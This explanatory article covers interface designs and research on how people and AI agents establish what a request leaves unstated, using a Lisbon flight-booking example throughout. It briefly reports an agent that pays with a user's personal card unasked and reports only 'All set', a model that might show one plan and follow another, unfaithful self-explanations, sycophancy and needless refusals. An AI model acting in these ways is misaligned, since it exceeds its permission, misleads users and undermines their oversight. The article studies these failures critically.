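# Explicit interfaces for shared understanding between people and AI systems

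## What is left unstated when a person asks an AI system for something?

An explicit interface is a part of a computer system's display or controls that shows an otherwise hidden assumption, goal, plan or rule and lets the user act on it. For example, a chatbot might ask how many guests are coming before it writes a menu, or a coding tool might list its next steps and let the programmer remove some of them. Designers build these interfaces because people increasingly give computers instructions in ordinary language, which leaves out a great deal. The system has to decide whatever the person did not mention, usually without showing the person what it decided. The theory behind these interfaces comes largely from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and much of it is decades older than the language models researchers now apply it to.

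"Alignment" here means agreement between a person and a system while the person is using it. The better-known sense, training a model to have acceptable aims, is related but separate.

### An invented request

Suppose a woman types "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference in May" to an AI agent that can browse websites and make purchases for her. Her request leaves out much of what the agent needs to know. The conference opens on a Tuesday morning, and she might want to fly on Monday evening or at dawn on Tuesday. She lives within reach of two airports. She has a rough price in mind, and her employer has a rule about refundable fares that she half remembers. Her back is bad, so she won't take a middle seat. Her browser has two saved payment cards. She doesn't mention a return flight. She also doesn't say whether the agent may spend money now or should show her some options first.

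Each of these points must be settled before the agent can book a ticket, and the agent uses its defaults for any she doesn't specify. People tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). An agent can be able to book any of the possible trips and still have no way to tell which one she means.

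Agents handle incomplete requests badly, at least in tests from 2026. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios in which a simple request hides a requirement about accessibility, privacy, serious risk or context, which an agent could discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of each kind of gap separately. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, agents' completion rate fell 57.2 percentage points below the rate for fully specified tasks. When there were gaps in context, agents used an average of 66,600 extra tokens (the units of text a model processes) with no gain in success. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0. This last kind of failure is the hardest for a user to catch; in the Lisbon case,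 it would be an otherwise good ticket that breaks the employer's rule on fares.

### From working the controls to describing the result

On an airline's website the same woman would pick an airport from a menu, click on a date, choose a fare and type in a card number. The compulsory fields would be a nuisance, but they would make her decide details such as the date before she could continue. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes the change from this form to her one-line request as a move from invoking specific operations to describing an intended outcome. It notes that computing has long had outcome-based languages. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, users state what data they want and leave the retrieval to the machine. But SQL has a strict grammar, while a request in English can take almost any form.

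The standard account of what stands between a person and a machine comes from the psychologist Donald Norman. People have goals, machines have physical controls and states, and the two rarely match. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) gave the example of a bather who cares about temperature and total flow but has one tap for hot water and one for cold, so making the bath hotter at the same flow means turning both at once. Norman called the distance from a person's goals to the right physical actions the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the system's state to a judgement about whether it meets those goals. His own refrigerator had both problems. Its two dials, marked "freezer" and "fresh food", affected each other, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time he no longer remembered what he had changed.

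A single-lever bath tap gives people direct control over the quantities they care about, and a natural-language request can seem to do the same. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) partly agree, arguing that language models narrow the gulf of execution because users no longer have to specify actions. But users still have to work out their intentions, which older interface research mostly took as given. They call this new difficulty the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them.

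Subramonyam and colleagues use the example of a request to "write a toast for Taylor". Someone who types only that has probably not worked out what a good toast would involve, such as which stories to tell or how long to speak. This is the capability gap. Someone who has worked it out may still struggle to find words that make the model produce it, which is the instruction gap. The intentionality gap appears when the model returns a toast. Someone who never planned one has nothing to compare it with, so they will find it hard to judge whether the model could do better. People also tend to fix on the first solution they see and then polish it. The three gaps are based on older cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing products, so they are a theory of where users get stuck, not a measurement of how often they do. Better models seem most likely to shrink the instruction gap. The other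 two depend on the person, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design problem.

### Why terse requests work between people

The woman's message would have been adequate if she had sent it to a colleague who usually books her travel. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain why. People who talk to each other rely on common ground, meaning what they know they both know, and they add to it as they talk. To do so, they need only believe, speaker and listener alike, that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Alan can't be confident that she understood his question until she says "no".

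Speakers look for positive evidence of this sort, such as a nod or a fitting reply, rather than assuming that silence means success. They also try to limit the effort they and their partners spend together, and it often takes less effort to say something rough and let the partner help repair it than to compose a complete statement alone. So the short request to Lisbon is a sensible way to open a conversation, because the colleague would help clarify it by writing back "Monday night again?"

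AI systems often skip their share of the work of establishing common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which tests GPT-4.1 on a task that needs dialogue and repair, lists a tendency to answer in a single turn among the habits that earlier research found harmful to grounding. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave incomplete questions to research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. Every agent most often answered without recognising that anything was missing. Agents that did recognise it usually stated an assumption and carried on, and few asked the user. In three of four conditions, the runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than the runs in which the agent noticed nothing. Perhaps agents notice only the worst gaps, which would make the comparison unfair. But the result also fits Clark and Brennan's account,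 since an assumption stated in a finished report has not become common ground if the user has not replied to it.

A smooth response can create false evidence of understanding. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large Xerox photocopier with a computerised help system. Two users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The whole stack was meant to go in the feeder, but they loaded only the first page, pressed Start and got four copies of it. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display, which showed that the copies were ready. That seemed to answer her. She put in page two, but the machine's next step required an empty feeder, so each side was waiting for the other. The machine's sensors had detected a document in the feeder and a press of the button, neither of which revealed the mistake. An AI system's message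 "Your flight is booked" can reassure a traveller in the same way, even if the flight isn't the one they wanted.

The copier's designers based the help system on the idea that people act by carrying out plans, so a machine that identifies the plan can give the right guidance. Suchman thought this had the relationship between plans and actions backwards. A plan is a resource that people consult and depart from as they act, and it stays vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Suchman compares it to a map, which can omit most of the detail because the traveller can also see the terrain. People often discover what they want only when they see it. The woman may learn that she would pay extra for a direct flight when she sees the seven-hour layover on the cheap one.

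Suchman also reports an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, until the students gave up and called it impossible. Suchman takes this to show that each explanation produced new material, and that the students had no fixed stock of background assumptions to copy out. If so, no interface could display all the assumptions behind a request. It may not need to, because by Clark and Brennan's criterion, people need only enough understanding to serve the current purpose. For a flight, that might mean half a dozen items, though choosing the right ones is difficult in practice.

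### Agreeing on what, on how, and on whether it worked

Terry and colleagues group what a user and an AI system need to agree on into three objectives, which follow the order of an interaction.

Specification alignment is agreement on the desired outcome. The user describes the outcome, checks the system's interpretation and corrects it until it is close enough. For the Lisbon trip, the agent might show "one return ticket, out Monday evening, back Thursday night, aisle seat, under €300", and the woman might change Thursday to Friday. The user may also adjust to the system, as when she learns that the agent cannot book with a certain airline. The check can come before the system acts, during the work or afterwards. Terry and colleagues accept acting first when a wrong result is easy to fix, as with a few lines of code, but they want the check to come first when an action is costly, unsafe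 or irreversible, which would include buying a non-refundable fare.

Process alignment is agreement on how the system will produce the outcome, such as which booking sites it uses or which personal details it shares. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) gives a flight-booking example in which only process alignment fails. An agent finds a suitable flight, discovers that the company payment account has expired, pays with the user's saved personal card and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The user has the right flight but does not know that their personal card was charged. The agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay.

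Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand the result. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that an output meets the goal from comprehending it, and comprehension is much harder when the output is a few hundred lines of code. When an AI system books a flight, the user mostly needs to verify the result. Long and Chilton contrast a bare confirmation with a message that the ticket costs $350 and the flight lands 30 minutes after the requested deadline, next to a button for finding an earlier flight.

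The scheme maps fairly neatly onto the older one. Specification alignment corresponds to Norman's gulf of execution and evaluation alignment to the gulf of evaluation. Process alignment touches both, since people inspect a process partly to steer it and partly to check the work. The boundary between "what" and "how" can shift, though. The choice of card is a detail of method to the traveller, but it may be what matters most to her employer's accountant. Terry and colleagues support their categories mainly by fitting them to existing products, such as the image generator Midjourney and the coding assistant Copilot. That is a fair test of whether the categories describe real designs, but it gives little evidence of how much users gain when a designer attends to them.

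### Unstated, latent and tacit

"Hidden" covers several conditions that need different remedies. A factor is unstated when the request or the response leaves it out, although someone could put it into words. The woman's price limit is unstated, and a direct question would bring it out if she has settled on one. Systems also leave factors unstated. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a coding assistant that works from a written requirements document fills every gap with its own default, and nobody reviews those defaults until one fails.

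A latent factor is something inside the system that affects its output but does not appear in it. For instance, the agent's model might represent the woman as a business traveller because she mentioned a conference, and rank expensive flexible fares higher as a result. The itinerary would not show this. Asking the agent might not reveal it either, because the agent's description of itself may not match the computation that ranked the fares. Exposing a latent factor can therefore require tools that read the model's internal activity.

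Tacit knowledge is what people know or can do but cannot fully state. Suchman opens with navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who steer by wind, waves and stars and can point towards their destination at any moment, yet cannot describe their course. Subramonyam and colleagues note that it is hard to give instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, because making it reminds people of the steps. Our traveller may recognise a miserable itinerary at a glance without having a rule that identifies it. Questions help little with such knowledge, so showing her three itineraries might work better.

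Something loosely similar happens on the machine's side. A diffusion image generator, unlike a person drawing, starts from random noise and refines it step by step. For such cases, Terry and colleagues suggest a "surrogate process", a simplified stand-in that users can read and edit. One spreadsheet tool they discuss turns its generated code into plain-language steps and regenerates the code from the user's edits. The user gets real control by editing a description that is easier to follow than the actual mechanism.

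### Agreement in use and alignment in training

Developers already train models to follow instructions, for example by having people compare outputs and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. The interface these people use affects the quality of their feedback, and so how the model behaves towards everyone. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that the annotators who supplied preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses on one screen, and describes a newer tool that splits two long answers into separate claims so that annotators can compare them point by point. But better interfaces for annotators cannot supply the facts of a particular trip, because no annotator knew about this woman's back.

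Long and Chilton base their October 2026 position paper on that limit. They argue that developers cannot fully encode people's intentions in a model beforehand, because those intentions are rarely complete or stable before people use the system. They therefore count clarifying questions, pauses and corrections as alignment mechanisms in their own right, through which alignment is "negotiated, maintained, and repaired after deployment". They add two objectives, both about repeated use, to the three from Terry and colleagues. Adaptation concerns what an agent should carry forward. For example, a user who once accepts a more distant airport to save $100 may not want that trade-off on every later trip. Recalibration concerns the user, who may start to read only the summary after several good bookings, whether or not the agent's record justifies it.

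There is a strong case that training cannot do everything. It's less clear that interface design can be kept separate from training, and the paper offers no experiment on this. An agent that fails to notice a gap in a request will not ask about it, however well the question box is designed, and noticing depends heavily on training. A displayed plan or list of assumptions also helps the user only if the system then acts on it, and a model with bad aims could show her one plan and follow another. Terry and colleagues acknowledge this limit by leaving deceptive AI outside their scope.

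## What kinds of interface bring out what is unstated?

A system can give its user a wrong idea of what guides it even if it has no bad aims. *From Unilateral Behavioral Tuning to Human–AI Co-Configuration* (Chang and Wang, 2026) pictures the problem as an iceberg. Above the waterline is what the system says and does. Below it are the stable beliefs, intentions, understanding and values that users assume lie behind the behaviour, and what a language model supplies, which the paper describes as next-word prediction plus patterns picked up in training. People easily confuse the two. If a booking agent writes "I know you hate early starts", the traveller may expect it to avoid dawn flights next month too, though nothing binds it to do so. The paper's description of language models is contested, but its argument requires only that users can't inspect what, if anything, a system is committed to.

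### Three paradigms and an adjustable contract

Chang and Wang sort ways of working with AI into three paradigms. In free-form interaction, the user asks and a general-purpose model answers, without any setup. This is fine for light tasks, but assumptions stay hidden and expectations drift over longer work. In behavioural engineering, which they consider the current paradigm, developers tune a model's outputs so that it appears helpful, harmless and honest. They say this has improved usability and safety, but models still have faults such as agreeing with users at the expense of truth, or refusing a harmless request because of an alarming word. Success can even make the iceberg problem worse, because people more easily believe that a fluent system understands them. Chang and Wang don't expect education to solve this, since both experts and novices over-rely on automation and training does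 little to reduce it.

Chang and Wang call their third paradigm human-AI co-configuration. The user and the system settle goals, constraints and standards of evidence as they work, and keep revising them. The main device is an interaction contract, an explicit account of a task that users can adjust. It covers goals, evidence thresholds, boundaries and fallback policies. For the Lisbon trip, the goal might be to arrive before the conference opens on Tuesday. The evidence threshold might require the agent to check a fare on the airline's own site before quoting it. A boundary might forbid any payment without approval, and the fallback might be to send two options if no direct flight fits the budget. Chang and Wang also want indicators that warn users when they are likely to misread a system's behaviour, and shared protocols for what each side does when goals or confidence change.

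The paper is a three-page workshop proposal with no system or user study. Some of the clauses also can't be as binding as the word "contract" suggests. Ordinary software can enforce the payment rule by blocking the card until the traveller approves. But an evidence threshold depends on the model's judgement about whether it has checked enough, so writing it down doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

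Parts of the idea exist in working systems. *DoubleAgents* (2025) helps people coordinate with others. While the work goes on, users can refine the agent's coordination policies, the tone of its emails and the conditions under which it must stop.

### Three kinds of gap

A contract that covered every open point in a request would be pages long, so a designer has to know which points need the user's input. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell by dividing the specification gap, the difference between what a request states and what the task requires, into three kinds.

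An underconstrained gap is one that any reasonable choice will fill. If two aisle seats are free on the Monday flight, the traveller won't mind which one she gets. In an underexpressed gap, the user has an answer but has not given it, such as her refusal to take a middle seat. In an indeterminate gap, the user has not yet formed an answer, as with the seven-hour layover. She still has a preference to form, and will accept one fare and reject the other when she sees them.

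The question "Window or aisle?" recovers a preference from someone who has one, helps someone who hasn't thought about it form one, and wastes the time of someone who doesn't care. So a list of interface features won't help a designer much unless it also covers what each feature assumes about the user.

To see what existing systems assume, Ram and colleagues reviewed papers published in eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026. Each paper had to present a concrete system, prototype or technique that let people express varied goals and helped produce something open-ended, such as a text, a program or a design. The search returned 1,352 records. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts separately and agreed to reject 977. They read the other 375 papers in full, excluded 182, and added five that the search had missed, for a total of 198.

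The researchers coded what each design assumes about its users, because they couldn't tell from a paper what the users had in mind. A tool counts as addressing an indeterminate gap if it treats its users as undecided, whether or not they were. Two people coded the same sample of 50 papers, and one person coded each of the rest. The table lists the mechanisms they found for each gap and the weakness of each mechanism.

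| Gap | What systems do | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Fill in a default that the user can change; turn each open point into a control; make a guess and revise it as evidence arrives | The user may not notice that the system made a choice |
| Underexpressed | Propose a reading and ask for confirmation; offer a short list; accept an example in place of a description; ask diagnostic questions | The list may lack the right answer, or the user may have no example to hand |
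| Indeterminate | Ask open questions; propose candidates; use each choice to generate the next candidates | A different set of candidates would have led the user to want something else |

One system in the review builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken commands. If a user asks for a sound without specifying its volume or position, the system picks both. Another lets people set up a camera to watch for events. It accepts example images because a parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to write down the criteria. A third gives designers a canvas for arranging sketches and pictures before they have a fixed concept, and generates new images from the arrangement.

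How much the system shapes the final intent tends to depend on how much the user has already decided. Systems steer undecided users most, fill in the details for users with a broad target, and mainly accept corrections from users with a settled one. Ram and colleagues conclude that people arguing over whether the user or the system should be in control should first ask what the user can supply at that moment. This is persuasive, but their evidence comes from reviewing how people have designed systems. They didn't test whether, for example, showing candidates to undecided users serves them better than asking open questions.

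### What most systems leave out

The usual approach to all three gaps is to produce something and ask for a reaction. Generating a draft takes little effort, and people often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. But it works poorly for users who already know what they want. A traveller set on an aisle seat on a Monday evening flight gains nothing from rejecting itineraries until one happens to match. Ram and colleagues object that designers treat recognition as a universal fallback, even for these users.

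They also report that systems seldom make intent a separate object. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that users can rarely inspect, revise and reuse an explicit representation of intent. In the later discussion, they say that many systems do keep such a representation and let people refine it, but that users can rarely apply it as a tool to other material. The later claim seems safer. In the Lisbon case, it would mean that many systems let a traveler correct a saved list of travel preferences, but few let them drag that list onto a hotel search.

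Few systems record who contributed what. One design tool does, using the fill of each box to show whether the person or the AI wrote it. Without such a record, people may remember the system's suggestions as their own ideas.

The most striking omission is that almost none of the 198 papers describes a system that separates a tentative wish from a firm decision, so "I might stay until Friday" and "I must be there by nine on Tuesday" are treated alike. Ram and colleagues treat commitment as independent of clarity, since a system can be sure what a user is considering while the user is far from decided. In that case, they would have the system show a preview. A firm commitment could justify going ahead.

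This failing may be less general than it sounds. Airline websites have long separated a tentative choice from a commitment with a basket and a "Pay now" button. The review covers open-ended creative work and excludes tools for configuration or operational control, so it provides little evidence about booking agents. In writing or drawing, a wrong draft does little harm, so designers have less reason to ask how serious the user is. The distinction between tentative and committed choices matters more as the same conversational style spreads to agents that can spend money.

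### Writing out what each side means

A user can state a goal and be fully committed to it, yet mean something different from what the AI system understands. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) uses the example of a science-camp poster with muted colours, formal lettering and a lot of text. Someone asks an AI agent to make it "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", and the agent returns bright colours, rounded letters and cartoons. The requester had pictured less text, bolder shapes and something to make a child curious, which also fits the request.

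Subramonyam, who also led the work on the gulf of envisioning, and the other two call this conceptual misalignment. They distinguish it from a simple lack of common ground. Both sides know which poster they are discussing, who it is for and what the requester asked. They differ over what "appealing" involves here. To describe the difference, the paper defines a situated conceptual frame, which is one party's interpretation of a concept for a particular task. It has eight elements:

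$$\mathcal{F} = (A, \mathcal{V}, v, R, C, O, W, CF)$$

$A$ is the set of attributes the collaborator treats as relevant, such as colour. $\mathcal{V}$ holds the possible values of each attribute, and $v$ gives the preferred one, so $v(\text{colour})$ might be "bright". $R$ stands for relations among the elements, such as larger type needing more spacing. $C$ contains constraints on which combinations are acceptable, and $O$ contains the directions in which to push the result. $W$ gives the importance of each element. $CF$, the conceptual field, is the broader idea that organises the rest.

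The two frames for the poster look roughly like this. Most entries come from *Alignment Games*, but the relations and the agent's constraint and priority are illustrative. The values row lists only the preferred values.

| Element | Requester | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Amount of text, shapes, colour | Colour, lettering, pictures |
| Values | Little text, bold shapes, bright colours | Bright colours, rounded letters, cartoons |
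| Relations | Less text leaves room for larger shapes | Rounded letters go with cartoons |
| Constraints | A child can understand it from across the room | All the original text stays |
| Direction | Simplicity and curiosity | Playfulness |
| Importance | Readability above novelty | Novelty above readability |
| Conceptual field | Children's museum display | Birthday invitation |

A second definition lists the places where two frames, $\mathcal{F}_i$ and $\mathcal{F}_j$, can diverge for a task $T$:

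$$\Delta_T(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_j) = (\Delta_A, \Delta_V, \Delta_R, \Delta_C, \Delta_O, \Delta_W, \Delta_{CF})_T$$

There are seven components because $\Delta_V$ covers both possible and preferred values. The notation is more a checklist than a calculation, since it can't measure how far apart two frames are, but it is still useful for the poster. The two frames match on colour. The largest problem is in $\Delta_A$, where the agent's frame leaves out the amount of text, so adjusting the attributes it does have will never fix the poster. The frames also differ in constraints, direction, importance and conceptual field. The rounded letters are another difference, because the requester never thought about lettering, but a harmless one. *Alignment Games* requires only enough alignment for the task, so the two sides can leave it alone.

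In practice the requester can't see the agent's column. She thinks a poster looks "too childish", which could refer to the colours, the cartoons, the lettering or the whole approach. If she types "make it less childish", the agent may mute the colours, the one thing it got right. The paper proposes that she choose her next step, or "move", by considering how precisely she has located the problem, whether the difference matters for the task, and how much effort a repair would take. Effort includes the risk of disturbing parts that were already fine.

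She hasn't located the problem yet, so the first step should help her find it. The agent could show two versions, one without the cartoons and one with half the text. Suppose she finds the second much closer to what she wants. She could then edit the frame directly by adding "amount of text", setting it low and ranking readability above novelty. This is precise, but she would have to think of each step. She could instead say "treat it as a museum display, not a birthday invitation", which is a single step but might change everything, including the colours. Or she could tell the agent that the poster will hang across a school hallway. That fact calls for fewer words and bigger shapes but gives no reason to drop the bright colours. By the paper's considerations, mentioning the hallway looks like the best choice, perhaps with an instruction to keep the colours. She can then check the new version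 by looking at it from across a room. If she had disliked nearly everything, the museum comparison would probably be better.

*Alignment Games* lists more than 30 such moves in three families. Some change the information that goes into an interpretation, some change the reasoning, and some edit the resulting frame. The boundaries between the families aren't sharp. "This will be viewed from across a school hallway" changes the information, while the similar "Imagine a five-year-old seeing this from across the hallway" changes the reasoning. This distinction comes from theories of human thinking, which treat being told a fact and imagining a scene as different processes. It isn't clear that the difference matters for a language model, which receives both as text.

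Nobody has yet tested whether people repair misunderstandings faster with these moves. The framework's creators developed it through more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to breakdowns that users had reported with three existing systems. One system helped teachers write quiz questions but had trouble identifying what to focus on in a text. The paper suggests showing the teacher what the system counts as "important", such as how often a name appears, and letting the teacher replace this with causal explanations. The paper notes that its diagnosis of each breakdown may be wrong.

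### A frame that people could edit

Several built systems come close to an editable frame. *NeuroSync* (2025) shows programmers the tasks a model has inferred from a request, and how those tasks connect, so that they can correct them before the model writes any code. *Intent Tagging* (2025) lets users guide slide creation with small editable tags. Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative tests, using *ToMigo*, a graphic design tool that Subramonyam also worked on. The user supplies a short brief and some reference images, and a model writes a graph of design decisions, with labelled links that explain how one decision supports another. For instance, a vivid blue might support a cartoon style. Users can edit, add or delete any decision. They can also lock a decision so that the system treats it as confirmed, which gives ToMigo a simple marker of commitment.

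In the first study, 120 people completed the task, and the analysis covered 280 of their design ideas. They rated how well the graph matched what they had in mind at 4.22 out of 5. Images generated from the graph scored 3.98, statistically equivalent to the 4.02 for images generated directly from the same brief and references. Participants couldn't edit the graph in this study, so the result shows that a model can write a frame people agree with, but that writing it down doesn't by itself improve the image.

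The same study gives a rough idea of how much a request leaves out. Before seeing any output, participants listed the features they wanted. About 49% of these were explicit in the brief, 35% were implied, and the other 16% were unrelated to it, contradicted it or had only a faint connection to it. Hegemann and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions evolve. Some may have evolved, but participants wrote the lists before there was any output to react to, so they may simply have underexpressed their intentions by leaving some features out of the brief.

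The second study tested editing. Hegemann and colleagues recruited 32 people, excluded one, and gave each either ToMigo or a chat interface for up to 15 minutes. ToMigo users agreed more strongly that the system had helped them work out how to generate the best possible design (3.88 against 3.07). This question addressed the capability gap, which they treat as difficulty in understanding the steps that lead to a design goal. They found no significant differences on questions about the other gaps in the gulf of envisioning. The study was small enough to miss modest benefits, and a single positive result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

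The interviews help explain the mixed results. One participant found it easier to edit decisions the system had already written than to fill in "empty boxes", and would never have thought of a term like "layered composition" unprompted. Another locked the colours once they were right and worked on the rest, but was also one of two participants who complained that the number of boxes was overwhelming. A third ran short of time to read them and went back to chat. An editable frame has to be short enough to read, so the designer still has to choose what to include.

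### Does a frame report what drives the output?

*Alignment Games* treats the AI's frame, here "bright colours, rounded letters, cartoons", as a working representation for the two sides to inspect and repair. A requester who sees this frame on the screen will naturally assume that these considerations produced the poster, but the paper explicitly doesn't assume this or claim that the frame reveals the model's internal state. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for caution on general grounds, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without special access to how it reached that answer.

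Experiments suggest that such reports are informative but unreliable. The closest match to the importance element of a frame comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character chose between options of one kind, such as flats, according to five random weights that never appeared in the training examples. The researchers estimated the weights the models were using from thousands of new choices, then asked the models to state them. Stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models without this training scored close to zero, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually like. Further training in accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75, but at that level the reported weights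 would still account for only a little over half of the variation in the real ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do. They helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. Among the commercial models, larger ones did not clearly give more helpful explanations.

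Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify a text and then make the smallest edit that would change their own classification. If the classification changed, the model had correctly identified something it relied on. Larger models succeeded far more often. When the researchers first asked a model to name the key evidence for its decision, its edits matched human explanations better but changed its classification less often. The experiments cover only two-way classification, but asking for key evidence resembles asking for a frame, and in this study it made the models' accounts more convincing and less accurate.

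The risk is greatest when the system makes the poster first and explains it afterwards. ToMigo writes the graph first and turns its visual decisions into the prompt for the image generator, so the graph affects the image whether or not it describes anything inside the model that wrote it. The generator may not follow the graph, but a requester can check this for a single element by changing "little text" to "a lot of text" and seeing whether the poster changes. This check can't reveal a factor that the frame omits, such as an assumption the system has made about her.

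## When should an AI system ask, and does asking work?

If an agent lists everything it has assumed, the user still has to find the mistake. The agent could instead ask about the one point that matters, but each question interrupts her. Whether to ask depends on how unsure the agent is, how bad a wrong guess would be and how disruptive the question is.

### The rule for asking

Let $\theta$ stand for what the user wants, which the agent knows only as a set of possibilities with probabilities. Let $L(a, \theta)$ be the loss if the agent takes action $a$ when the user wants $\theta$. Without asking, the agent should take the action with the lowest expected loss, which is its best guess. If it asks and gets an answer $y$, it can revise its probabilities and pick the best action for that answer. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it has to average over the possible ones. The agent should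 ask when the expected loss falls by more than the question's cost, $c$:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,\theta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] \;>\; c$$

In the Lisbon example, suppose the agent must choose between a Monday evening flight and one at dawn on Tuesday. Correcting a wrong booking costs €120, and answering a question takes about €3 worth of the traveller's attention. She flew the evening before on seven of her last ten trips to morning events, so the agent estimates a 70% chance that she wants the Monday flight. Booking Monday without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × €120 = €36. Her answer would reduce this to zero for about €3 worth of attention, so the agent should ask.

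If she took the evening flight on 49 of her last 50 trips, the expected loss is 0.02 × €120 = €2.40, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should book. The break-even point is 97.5%. The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If the airline allowed free changes and a mistake caused only €8 worth of inconvenience, even an agent that was 70% sure should book, because 0.3 × €8 is also €2.40.

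A question must also bear on the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking about the user's deadline can help the agent choose between them, but asking which airline she prefers can't, even though the answer reveals something about her. In the paper's mathematical version, an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and it may first learn either the flip or an unrelated number between 1 and $K$. For $K$ above 2, the number carries more information ($\log K$ against $\log 2$), but learning it leaves the agent right only half the time, while learning the flip makes it right every time.

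Decision theorists were calculating the value of information this way by the 1960s. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied the idea to everyday software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can make the next move. His main example was LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. It read a message and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and went ahead if it was high. The expected utility of each option changes in a straight line with this probability, and the thresholds between the options are the points where the lines cross. The threshold for acting is higher when a mistake would do more harm. Horvitz's twelve principles also include considering the user's attention when timing a service.

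### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence in cases where it is right 70% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of €2.40 and books, but the real expected loss is €36, so booking costs €33 more per trip on average than asking. An agent that reports 70% when it should report 98% loses only €0.60 per trip on average, because it spends €3 on asking to avoid an expected loss of €2.40. Many needless questions could still do harm if the traveller learns to click through them without reading.

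An agent may also assign zero probability to the correct possibility. If it never considers that her employer might forbid non-refundable fares, it will estimate that asking about the rule has no value, and lowering $c$ won't change that estimate.

Huang and colleagues tested a simple version of the rule using the small open model Qwen3-4B. The model estimated its chance of success if it asked first and if it acted at once, and it asked when asking improved the estimate by more than a set threshold. This raised its score on travel planning from 26.7% to 49.2%, but lowered its score on a game of twenty questions from 49.1% to 39.0%. They didn't test why. The model may have estimated its chances poorly, or a threshold tuned for a whole family of tasks may not have suited the game.

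Their own method, CLEAT, replaces the agent's stated confidence with measured outcomes. During training, the agent reaches some point $h$ in a conversation and runs the rest of the task several times, sometimes asking about a missing item $z$ and sometimes carrying on as it normally would. The value of the question to this agent, following its current policy $\pi$, is

$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h)$$

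where $Q^\pi$ is the average result after asking and $V^\pi$ the average result of carrying on. A small predictor learns these differences, and the finished system asks when the predicted value is above zero. The classical rule assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer, but this version allows for an agent that wastes it. In one case, a user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this preference into a search that didn't work, while the trained one found a matching itinerary.

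CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings, though its lead was sometimes smaller than the variation between training runs. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

### Asking people about their preferences

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of which kinds of question work with real people. Each of its 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then used each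 person's input to predict their verdicts on new cases, and was scored on the probability it gave to their actual answers.

On all three subjects, asking questions led to better predictions than having no information, although for email addresses only the invented cases made a significant difference. GPT-4's questions beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, but each group had only 20 to 30 people and the difference on moral questions wasn't significant. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less.

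For email addresses, predictions were slightly less accurate with the paragraphs participants wrote than with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Judging a concrete case can reveal a preference that a person misstated in a general description.

Each participant had agreed to spend the same five minutes answering questions. The study therefore shows that a model can ask useful questions, but not whether it can tell when an interruption is worthwhile.

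### Do agents ask when they should?

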